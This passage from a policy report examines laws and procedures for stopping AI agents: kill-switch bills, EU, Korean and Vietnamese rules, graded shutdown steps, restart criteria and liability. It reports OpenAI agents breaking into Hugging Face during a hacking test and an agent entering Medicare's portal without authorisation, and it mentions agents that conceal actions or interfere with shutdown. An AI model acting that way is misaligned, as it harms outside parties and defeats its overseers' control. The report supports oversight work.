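Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's wording fits that case badly, possibly in part because of timing. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

The biggest obstacle is the exclusion for structured testing, since the agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test, because they were still trying to score well when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could answer that a test does not extend beyond its controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that answer because it requires a controlled environment, and the open internet is not one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not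 define, so a court could decide either way. Adding a sentence to the bill that says harm to outsiders is never part of a test would remove the doubt.

The attack involved a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out, but the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. An order about Sol would meet the requirement that the technology be offered to third parties, if revenue from OpenAI's earlier models satisfied the 500-million-dollar test. It would be harder to show that the unreleased model meets this requirement.

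An incident must also have occurred before the Secretary can act, but concealment or interference with a shutdown counts as one, so the Secretary need not wait for damage. Officials would also have to know about the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its 15-day deadline to report would have fallen on 4 August. By 29 July the company had already shut down the last known version of the models. A 15-day limit therefore does little to help officials stop an incident, though the reports are useful for learning from it afterwards.

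Finally, the order would go to OpenAI, not to the firms that supply its servers. Perez lists this as a gap in the bill, along with the lack of any measure for chips or electricity. If a developer had lost control of its own systems, the bill would not let the Secretary order its cloud company to act instead. The bill might separately cover a cloud company that resells the model to its own customers, if the company earned enough from those sales, but it would not cover one that only rents out machines.

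### Emergency buttons and other American proposals

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials act before an incident occurs. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties. This power might have applied to OpenAI's tests in July, because testing is part of development, but officials would still have needed to know what the agents were doing.

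Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors have since had to deal with a dispute over whether the bill should override stricter state laws. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep those laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast reported that the text of that version had not been released.

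Two bills called the AI Emergency Button Act have made less progress. The Senate bill, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The bill could still go through the ordinary procedure. ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. As far as is publicly known, neither chamber has since voted on either bill.

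Leaving the decision to the company avoids giving officials a new power, but it would not have changed much in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents. Its staff let them run because they did not recognise the danger.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for finding agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The bill would not create any new power to stop agents, but the guidelines could still help officials do so, since they cannot order a company to halt agents that nobody has identified.

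Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". Perez notes that this covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, so it was more precise than the phrase in the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down. In certain circumstances, operators of computing clusters (large groups of linked machines) would have needed their own shutdown capability. No later American proposal that Perez examines extends the duty to them. SB 1047 would not have given officials the power to order the shutdown of a running model.

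On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch as one option, The Indian Express (2026) reports. The order leaves the decision on a shutdown duty for later.

The state laws passed so far deal mainly with reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Perez points out that neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to interrupt the model.

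### The EU's stop button and its market powers

The EU AI Act provides for two kinds of stop, controlled by different people. The first applies to a running system. Under Article 14, a company that provides a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Public authorities may not press that button themselves. Under Article 26(5), a company that uses the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may create a risk even when used as the provider instructs, and must then inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

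The second kind applies to whether a product can stay on the market, where public authorities do have power. Under Article 79, the authority can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the rules. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority must act itself if the company does not. Article 81 can extend a justified national measure to every member state. Under Article 82, authorities can demand changes to a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous, and under Article 83 they can restrict one whose required paperwork is missing.

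Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, including the models that many agents run on. If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Act defines the recall of a system to include "disabling the use" of it, so a recall could in effect switch off a system that customers are already running, even though Perez classes all these public powers as powers over market availability. A recall would be slow, though. Fifteen working days is three weeks, and OpenAI's agents took only a few days in July to get from the test to Hugging Face's machines. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also counted in days, and nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

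If a company puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, that company becomes the provider under the Act. The original firm must then supply information and reasonable technical access, but Perez observes that the Act requires this help for proving that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it. The new provider could therefore be responsible for stopping a system that only the original firm can stop.

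Many agents fall outside the rules on high-risk systems. The wholesaler's invoice agents probably would, because checking invoices is not among the sensitive uses the Act lists. The Commission could still act under Article 93 against the model they run on, but that would affect all of the model's other customers too.

### Korea's Article 60 and Vietnam's Article 12

South Korea has the more direct power. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown. The official must be acting "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike the American bill, the article does not require an incident to have already occurred. But it covers only physical danger, so it would not have applied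 to the stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

A more basic weakness is that the article lets the Minister of Science and ICT recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, but not require it. An official could therefore order a company to use a shutdown mechanism it was never required to install. Perez adds that no single agency is in charge, so in an emergency several could issue conflicting requests, or each could wait for another. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, did not solve this. It lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

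Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined. A separate transitional rule lets the authorities request that companies suspend older systems that pose a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

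| | EU AI Act | Korea, Article 60 | Vietnam, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a running system to stop | No public authority directly, though a recall may disable its use | The head of any central government agency | The competent state agency |
| What permits the order | For a recall, a risk combined with a breach of the rules | Imminent harm to life or body | A serious incident |
| Who must prepare the means to stop | The provider of a high-risk system | Nobody, since the minister can only recommend it | No separate duty, but developers and providers must act after an incident |
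| Power over sale or availability | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | None in this article | Recall |

The Korean and Vietnamese laws specify who may give an order more clearly than who could carry it out. Neither names the cloud companies whose servers the agents run on.

### What seven out of forty means

Seven instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding stop provision: the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws, a second Korean law, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law. The Chinese rules mostly let regulators suspend a service that spreads illegal content or refuses to correct a fault. Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must cancel that customer's licence within 96 hours. The system keeps running for everyone else.

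The count of seven out of forty somewhat understates how much binding law exists. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international instruments, technical standards or company commitments, few of which could oblige anyone to stop. If the chatbot laws count as one, seven of the sixteen national and regional instruments on the list have a binding provision. Perez also leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI, such as rules for automated vehicles, and the June order shows how much a government can do with a statute written for another purpose.

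Only two of the seven, Korea's Article 60 and Vietnam's law, give a public official direct power over a system in operation. No instrument in Perez's survey covers the servers that agents run on, the chips or the electricity supply, and none provides for stops at several of these levels at once. An official who wanted to halt the freight broker's 400 agents on two clouds would therefore have no law in the survey designed for that task.

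### Thierer's objections and the sponsors' replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says a government is very unlikely to be able to use the kill switch immediately against a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. He is probably right about speed, because agents can steal a password in seconds, while officials would have to learn of the incident, consult two other departments and write an order. An order would be more useful against an attack that lasts for weeks or a company that refuses to act.

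The bill is open to misuse mainly because it defines lost control broadly and sets no expiry date for orders. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could look for a minor incident and argue that it required a long suspension. Thierer also sees a threat to free speech, because AI models are a means of communication. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly over the same concern.

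Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models, and that Commerce had to use export law "awkwardly" in June. Commerce's use of export law suggests that the government would still have a way to shut down models if the bill were rejected. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it. The bill would add a report to Congress and a way to challenge orders in court. It would guard better against abuse if orders also had to give reasons and expired after a short time unless the Secretary showed a new need, as Perez proposes for emergency orders to infrastructure firms.

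Thierer's second objection is that companies would do only what the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". The bill invites this criticism because it requires a shutdown capability but doesn't require anyone to test it before an emergency. A company could keep a switch that works in theory but fails when thousands of agents are running. Regular drills would address this objection better than dropping the requirement would. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues instead that good controls would help companies win customers.

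Some evidence supports requiring companies to build the means to stop their systems. Among the incidents in Perez's data that nobody stopped, 35 involved an agentic system that could be stopped in principle, but something needed to stop it was missing. In 30 of these, the missing element was technical, not legal. But only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the figures are weak evidence about fleets like OpenAI's.

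Thierer also fears that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones, which US law does not govern. For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the ability to shut it down should cost little, because Anthropic cut off all its users in under five hours without any such law. Obeying an order could cost much more, especially for customers. Barlet of Illumio warns in ITPro of economic harm if officials use a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards, though he also thinks predictable rules could make companies more willing to adopt AI.

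An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. The comparison goes too far, since the bill gives the government no technical access and a company that serves a model must already be able to cut off users. A forged order is a more realistic danger. The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine, so the department would have to work that out before sending its first order.

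Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it is much less clear about what a shutdown covers and how serious a loss of control must be. Rand Paul raised a similar worry in the Senate when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not require this of doctors, because of its revenue threshold, but a hospital could lose such software if the Secretary ordered the model it runs on offline.

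Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Congress could write narrower triggers without waiting for a study. For example, it could let the Secretary order a full shutdown only when a loss of control threatens serious harm, and allow milder measures, such as suspending one account, on weaker evidence.

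## Stopping in a safe order and deciding when to restart

A lawful, fast and justified stop order can still do damage, because working agents are usually partway through a task. If one of the wholesaler's agents sends a payment and halts before recording it, the ledger still shows an unpaid invoice, and the next agent to read the ledger may pay the supplier again.

Other agents run processes that need constant attention. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting that agent does not restart the plants, and their output takes days to recover.

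A stopped machine can also be dangerous because of the state it is left in. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters followed railway instructions to shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down a burning engine was reasonable, but this one was also keeping the train in place. Agents may also do jobs like this that nobody has written down.

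When a provider withdraws a model, all its customers lose it at the same time. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list beforehand which critical processes depend on which models. A backup also needs spare capacity. Suppose one provider serves 40 percent of the market, and its competitors, which serve the other 60 percent, can each take on a fifth more work. They can absorb work equal to 12 percent of the market, which leaves 70 percent of the displaced work that they cannot take on.

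### How process plants shut down

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite the emergency systems at these sites as an established form of kill switch. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

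IEC 60204-1, a machinery standard that Perez cites, distinguishes an immediate power cut (stop category 0) from a controlled stop followed by a power cut (category 1). MuleSoft's hard and soft stops for agents follow the same distinction. US regulators ordered a controlled stop when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, letting aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. A controlled stop for agents needs a deadline, since misbehaving agents could use the extra time. A program the agents cannot alter should cut them off after, for example, one minute, even if they have not finished.

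Plants also have automatic protection. Sensors, a control program and shutdown valves bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and usually also when power or a signal is lost. A fixed limit helps because nobody has to interpret it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensation. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. But attackers can target automatic protection too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

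Automatic limits miss some hazards that a worker would notice. US federal law gives workers the right to refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but leaves emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rule requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

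This division would suit the wholesaler. The night-shift clerk can recognise a wrong account number that the engineer on duty would have missed, so the clerk should be able to recommend a stop without asking a manager. The clerk does not know what else the agents are doing, so the engineer, who knows the system, should be able to order the stop. The company should also record the engineer's answer, because otherwise a recommendation is easy to ignore.

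### A graded sequence for agents

A plant operator can reduce the flow or isolate one unit before shutting everything down. The table lists similar measures for agents, from mild to severe, with a suggestion for who should control each. The last one can accompany any of the others.

| Measure | What changes | Who should be able to order it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A cap limits each agent's actions per minute | A monitor, automatically, or anyone on duty | The duty engineer lifts the cap |
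| Remove tools | Agents lose one ability, such as sending payments | The duty engineer | Return the tool once someone has explained the alarm |
| Make read-only | Agents can look things up but change nothing | The duty engineer | Compare the records with a clean copy, then restore permission |
| Pause | Inference stops and the program saves each agent's place | The duty engineer for one group, an executive for the fleet | Check what has changed since the pause, then resume |
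| End | Sessions close and credentials become invalid | An executive, or the duty engineer if none answers | Start new agents from records known to be good |
| Move to a backup or earlier model | Another model, a simple program or staff take over the work | The manager responsible for the service | Run both side by side, then move the work back in stages |

Milder measures are easier to undo, so more people can safely be allowed to order them. But each works only against certain kinds of harm. A cap on speed would have helped the port, where the problem was the number of requests, but it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing a password, which takes only one action. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it has an email account. Going back to an earlier model won't prevent the mistake from recurring if the fault is in the agents' instructions or data.

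The people in charge should therefore start with the mildest measure that would stop the harm, even if that means skipping several rows. They should shut the agents down at once if the expected damage during a slower stop is greater than the loss from interrupting their work.

Moving to a backup takes the most preparation. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain enough service during an AI interruption to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. The US continuity rules he cites for these sectors require recovery plans but not the ability to work without AI. A minimum level of service is a sensible target because keeping enough staff to replace every agent would defeat the purpose of having agents.

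### Stopping agents that handle payments

The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a "safe state", but does not define the term. For the wholesaler's payment agents, a workable definition would have four parts:

- No new payment leaves the company.
- The company knows what happened to every payment already sent.
- No agent can change suppliers' bank details.
- Staff can make urgent payments by hand.

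Suppose ten agents each send one payment a minute, and the bank takes 30 seconds to confirm each one. At any moment, about five payments are awaiting confirmation (10 × 0.5). If the average payment is 6,000 dollars, an instant stop leaves about 30,000 dollars' worth that the agents might pay again after a restart. The wholesaler can avoid this by stopping in the following order:

1. Withdraw the agents' permission to send payments and to edit suppliers' records.
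2. Ask the bank to hold payments to any account whose details changed that night.
3. Have a conventional program, with its own credential, ask the bank about the outstanding payments and enter the answers in the ledger.
4. Copy the records and logs to storage that the agents cannot reach.
5. End the sessions and revoke the agents' credentials.
6. Give staff a list of payments that cannot wait, such as wages.

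Only the bookkeeping has to finish first, and the agents don't have to do it. The bank already has the five payments, so waiting for its answers sends out no more money. If the bank is slow, the staff can mark those payments as unresolved and go on to the later steps. Giving every payment a unique reference number would also help prevent duplicate payments, as long as the bank rejects repeated numbers.

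The wholesaler could also make mistakes easier to reverse. Perez proposes a compulsory delay before certain instructions take irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles. With a one-hour hold, the wholesaler could recall the last 600 payments instead of asking 600 recipients to return the money, but every legitimate payment would arrive an hour late. Perez would limit the delay to actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

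### How a customer fought a shutdown in court

In July 2024, a customer of DigiCert obtained a court order to stop the company from revoking its certificates, although industry rules required the revocation. Certificates are files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. DigiCert had found that it left out an underscore in one method of checking who controls a website's name. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), the fault might have let impostors obtain certificates. Issuers that want browsers to trust them must follow the industry's Baseline Requirements, which give them 24 hours to revoke certificates once a check proves unreliable.

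The incident affected 83,267 website certificates, according to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public incident report. DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. One of them, Alegeus, runs a payment platform for health benefits. It told the court that it had to coordinate the replacement with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. On 30 July, a few hours before the deadline, the court issued a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates.

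To get such an order, an applicant must show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm and probably win the case, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour it. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the Baseline Requirements, summarises the arguments. Alegeus said that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, while a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert. The presentation's counterarguments are that industry rules require customers to accept immediate revocation and that the court had not seen all the contract documents. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing revocation.

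The order covered only one customer, but DigiCert postponed the revocation for everyone 51 minutes after receiving it. DigiCert (2024) gave a different reason for the delay, saying that some customers that ran critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. The company revoked all 83,267 certificates on 3 August, after five days instead of one. By then it had resolved its dispute with Alegeus, so the case did not settle whether a customer can block a required revocation.

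Nobody had clear authority to grant exceptions. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that Google could not waive the shared rules and DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. But DigiCert had been refusing every request for a delay, so it had no list of customers with exceptional needs. When it tried to make one on 31 July, so many customers reported hardship that the staff gave up the next day and let everyone who still needed time wait until 3 August. A provider that may have to withdraw a model could avoid this by asking customers in advance which uses are critical and checking their answers.

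The warnings also worked badly. Rowley reports that some customers took the email for a scam and others said they never received it. Obi (2024) forwarded the notice to a mailing list for network operators in *Digicert revoking certain certs failing CNAME validation*, and another member replied that only about 15 minutes remained. The US government's alert, CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), came out at 7 pm Eastern time on 30 July, three hours after DigiCert decided on the delay.

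One participant in the public discussion of the incident report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling customers. This would have prevented the lawsuit but interrupted the critical services that the delay protected. A reader of the article on the lawsuit made a better case for Alegeus, arguing that the company had undoubtedly authorised its own certificates, so a short delay posed little risk. The concern raised in the presentation is that other customers would make the same argument, and that court orders would become a routine way around security rules.

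A provider may not have time to hear objections before it stops harmful agents. It can stop them first, hear the affected customers within hours and restore particular uses that are safe, such as a hospital's read-only access to its records. Its contracts should state this procedure, because a customer that has agreed to it would find it harder to persuade a court to intervene. Affected people also need a prompt acknowledgement. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw hardly any response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

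### What to preserve before ending the agents

Ending a session can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, and Perez notes that a power cut can corrupt the logs. If the danger allows, responders should first cut the agents' outside access, then copy the evidence, and only then end the sessions. The copy should include:

- the agents' instructions, reasoning, messages and actions
- the launch log and the credentials each agent held
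- the exact versions of the model, the program and the monitor
- the alarms, and who decided what and when
- the records the agents could change, as they stood at the time of the stop.

The copies must be out of the agents' reach, because an agent that can edit its log can hide what it did. They also need protection from people, since they may contain customers' data and working passwords, and a saved copy of a dangerous model can be run again. Someone should also practise restoring from the copies.

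Few rules deal with any of this. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require weights and operating records to be preserved. Chinese rules on AI services that imitate human companions already require a provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops a service over a major security threat. Perez found no instrument that sets the order of the steps.

### Who may restart the agents, and on what evidence

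Stopping on weak evidence is reasonable when waiting would be dangerous, but there is usually time to find out more before restarting. Aviation treats the two decisions separately. The US regulator grounded the 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly. The Boeing 787, grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents, could fly again once operators had modified the battery system. Neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first. The regulator wanted proof that the risk was gone, which is a more practical standard than a complete explanation.

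For agents, comparable proof would require responders to reproduce the failure in a closed test and show that the repair prevents it. They should also have confirmed that no agents, copies or credentials from the incident are still active, and that the company's records match those of its bank or customers. The monitor should now detect the behaviour it missed, and staff should have rehearsed stopping the agents again.

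The operator knows most about the repair but loses money every day the agents are off, so it should not decide alone when to restart them, as OpenAI did when it resumed training. The person who ordered the stop is biased toward keeping the agents off, because they may be blamed if the agents restart and cause harm, but nobody blames them for the cost of waiting another week. That person may also lack the knowledge to assess a repair, as the wholesaler's clerk would.

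A fair arrangement is for whoever orders the stop to write down the reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and for someone else to decide whether the operator has met them. The person who gave the order should be heard but should not have a veto. (A duty engineer who pauses one agent and finds an obvious false alarm can simply undo the pause.)

An operator cannot overrule a government's order to stop, so the order has to provide for a restart. Perez's survey found no rule on who may authorise one. Perez proposes that emergency orders to infrastructure firms specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met.

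Restarting the agents in stages is safer because even good evidence that a repair worked can be wrong. Suppose the wholesaler's 300 agents each do 200 tasks a day, and the repair has left a fault that spoils one task in a thousand. Restarting all of them at once would spoil about 60 tasks a day, and restarting only some of them first would spoil fewer.

| Agents running | Tasks a day | Spoiled tasks expected | Chance of at least one |
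|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 30 | 6,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 300 | 60,000 | 60 | Almost certain |

If the wholesaler spends a day at each stage and checks every task, it will almost certainly find the fault by the end of the second day, with about seven spoiled tasks to correct. Restarting the whole fleet at once would spoil about 60 tasks on the first day. One error-free day with three agents would be weak evidence that the fault is gone, because it would happen more than half the time even with the fault present.

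The first stages should also be limited to work that is easy to check and undo, such as matching invoices, with payments added later. Mythos 5 also came back in stages, but by customer, starting with organisations on a government list. A small trial cannot reveal every problem. Hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, and three on their own might have shown nothing unusual. Each increase in the number of agents is therefore a new test, and the people watching it need the authority to go back a stage without asking for a new decision.

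## Who answers when a stop fails, comes late or was wrong

The right to order a stop, the means to carry it out and the knowledge that it is needed often belong to different parties. Perez considers this mismatch the central problem in halting AI agents. The mismatch also makes blame hard to assign afterwards, because each party can say it lacked the right, the means or the knowledge to act.

### Six gaps in responsibility

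Some people have authority over a system but no technical control of it. In San Francisco in 2022, a police officer pulled over a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise but had no means of keeping it still, and the car pulled away.

Others can stop an agent but lack clear authority to do so. LinkedIn could block hiQ, whose software copied data from LinkedIn's site, but hiQ obtained a court order against the block. A court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on copying more than five years later. Perez expects disputes over whether a website may block an AI agent to start from cases like this one.

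The person who sees the danger may have neither the authority nor the means to stop the agent. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child. The child has no account with the service, and the oven has no button that works without an account.

An automatic trigger can also have a threshold that nobody is responsible for. Suppose the wholesaler buys a monitor that alerts staff when agents change more than 50 suppliers' records in a night. The vendor chose 50 as a default, and the IT staff assume it was approved by the finance department, which has never heard of it. If agents corrupt 40 records in a night, the monitor works as designed and sends no alert.

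An order may also count as carried out without anyone checking. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had done so. An outsider can't easily confirm such a deletion, because anyone with access to a model can copy it quickly.

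The party that must carry out a stop may earn money until it does. When a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt in 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy.

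### How often nobody stops the system

Perez's incident study gives a rough idea of how common some of these gaps are. It uses the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harm and near harm from AI. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Removing 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

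In 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing the system afterwards did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records the incident as having no stop.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies made the decision themselves in 76 of them, agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

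In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
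| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a case of missing authority. American courts used it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it. The 340 unused stops are a different kind of failure, because somebody could have acted in those cases and can reasonably be asked why they did not.

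The 80 percent figure does not measure how often stops fail in general, because a stop that prevents harm rarely gets into a catalogue of harm. The classifications are also less certain than the totals suggest. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement, because most cases had no stop. They agreed in 60 percent of cases on whether a stop was feasible, against about 41 percent by chance. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

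The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest result. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it. Perez also counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a lack of authority, although no reliable technology exists to screen such content in advance. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 authority cases would make the split even. The finding that most physical harm lacks a technical stop depends much less on how harm from such content is classified.

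### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm was small. An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The website's owner didn't learn of the intrusion until almost three months later, which was the more serious failure.

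The times below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They are in Australian time, so the access falls in the early morning of 19 June.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Access on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email, 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
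| Email to first reading, 11 September | 35 hours | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| First reading to taking the site offline, 15 September | 4 days 4 hours | Services Australia |

OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing billions of past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Delaying publication of an unrepaired flaw is reasonable because others may exploit it, but a private warning to the website's owner carries little of that risk.

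An earlier warning email would have let Services Australia close the flaw sooner, but it would not have stopped the agent, whose access seems to have ended long before the warning. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the intrusion. For at least a month of that time, OpenAI knew about the flaw but could not repair it, and Services Australia did not know it was there.

Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. A minister's representative suggested briefing the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody in that exchange mentioned a rule about whom to tell.

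Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and also ordered a review of the government's own procedures. On 16 September, OpenAI published a reporting framework that puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". A deadline in hours would be more useful to the person whose system an agent has entered.

### Liability for not stopping, stopping late and stopping wrongly

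A company can fail to stop its agents, stop them too late or stop them for no good reason. Each mistake hurts different people, and a rule that punishes only one kind of mistake pushes the company towards another.

Lawsuits so far mostly concern the failure to prevent harm. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. They argue that a company cannot excuse itself by calling an agent's behaviour unpredictable, because published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether a company should be liable even when it took all reasonable care is still an open question.

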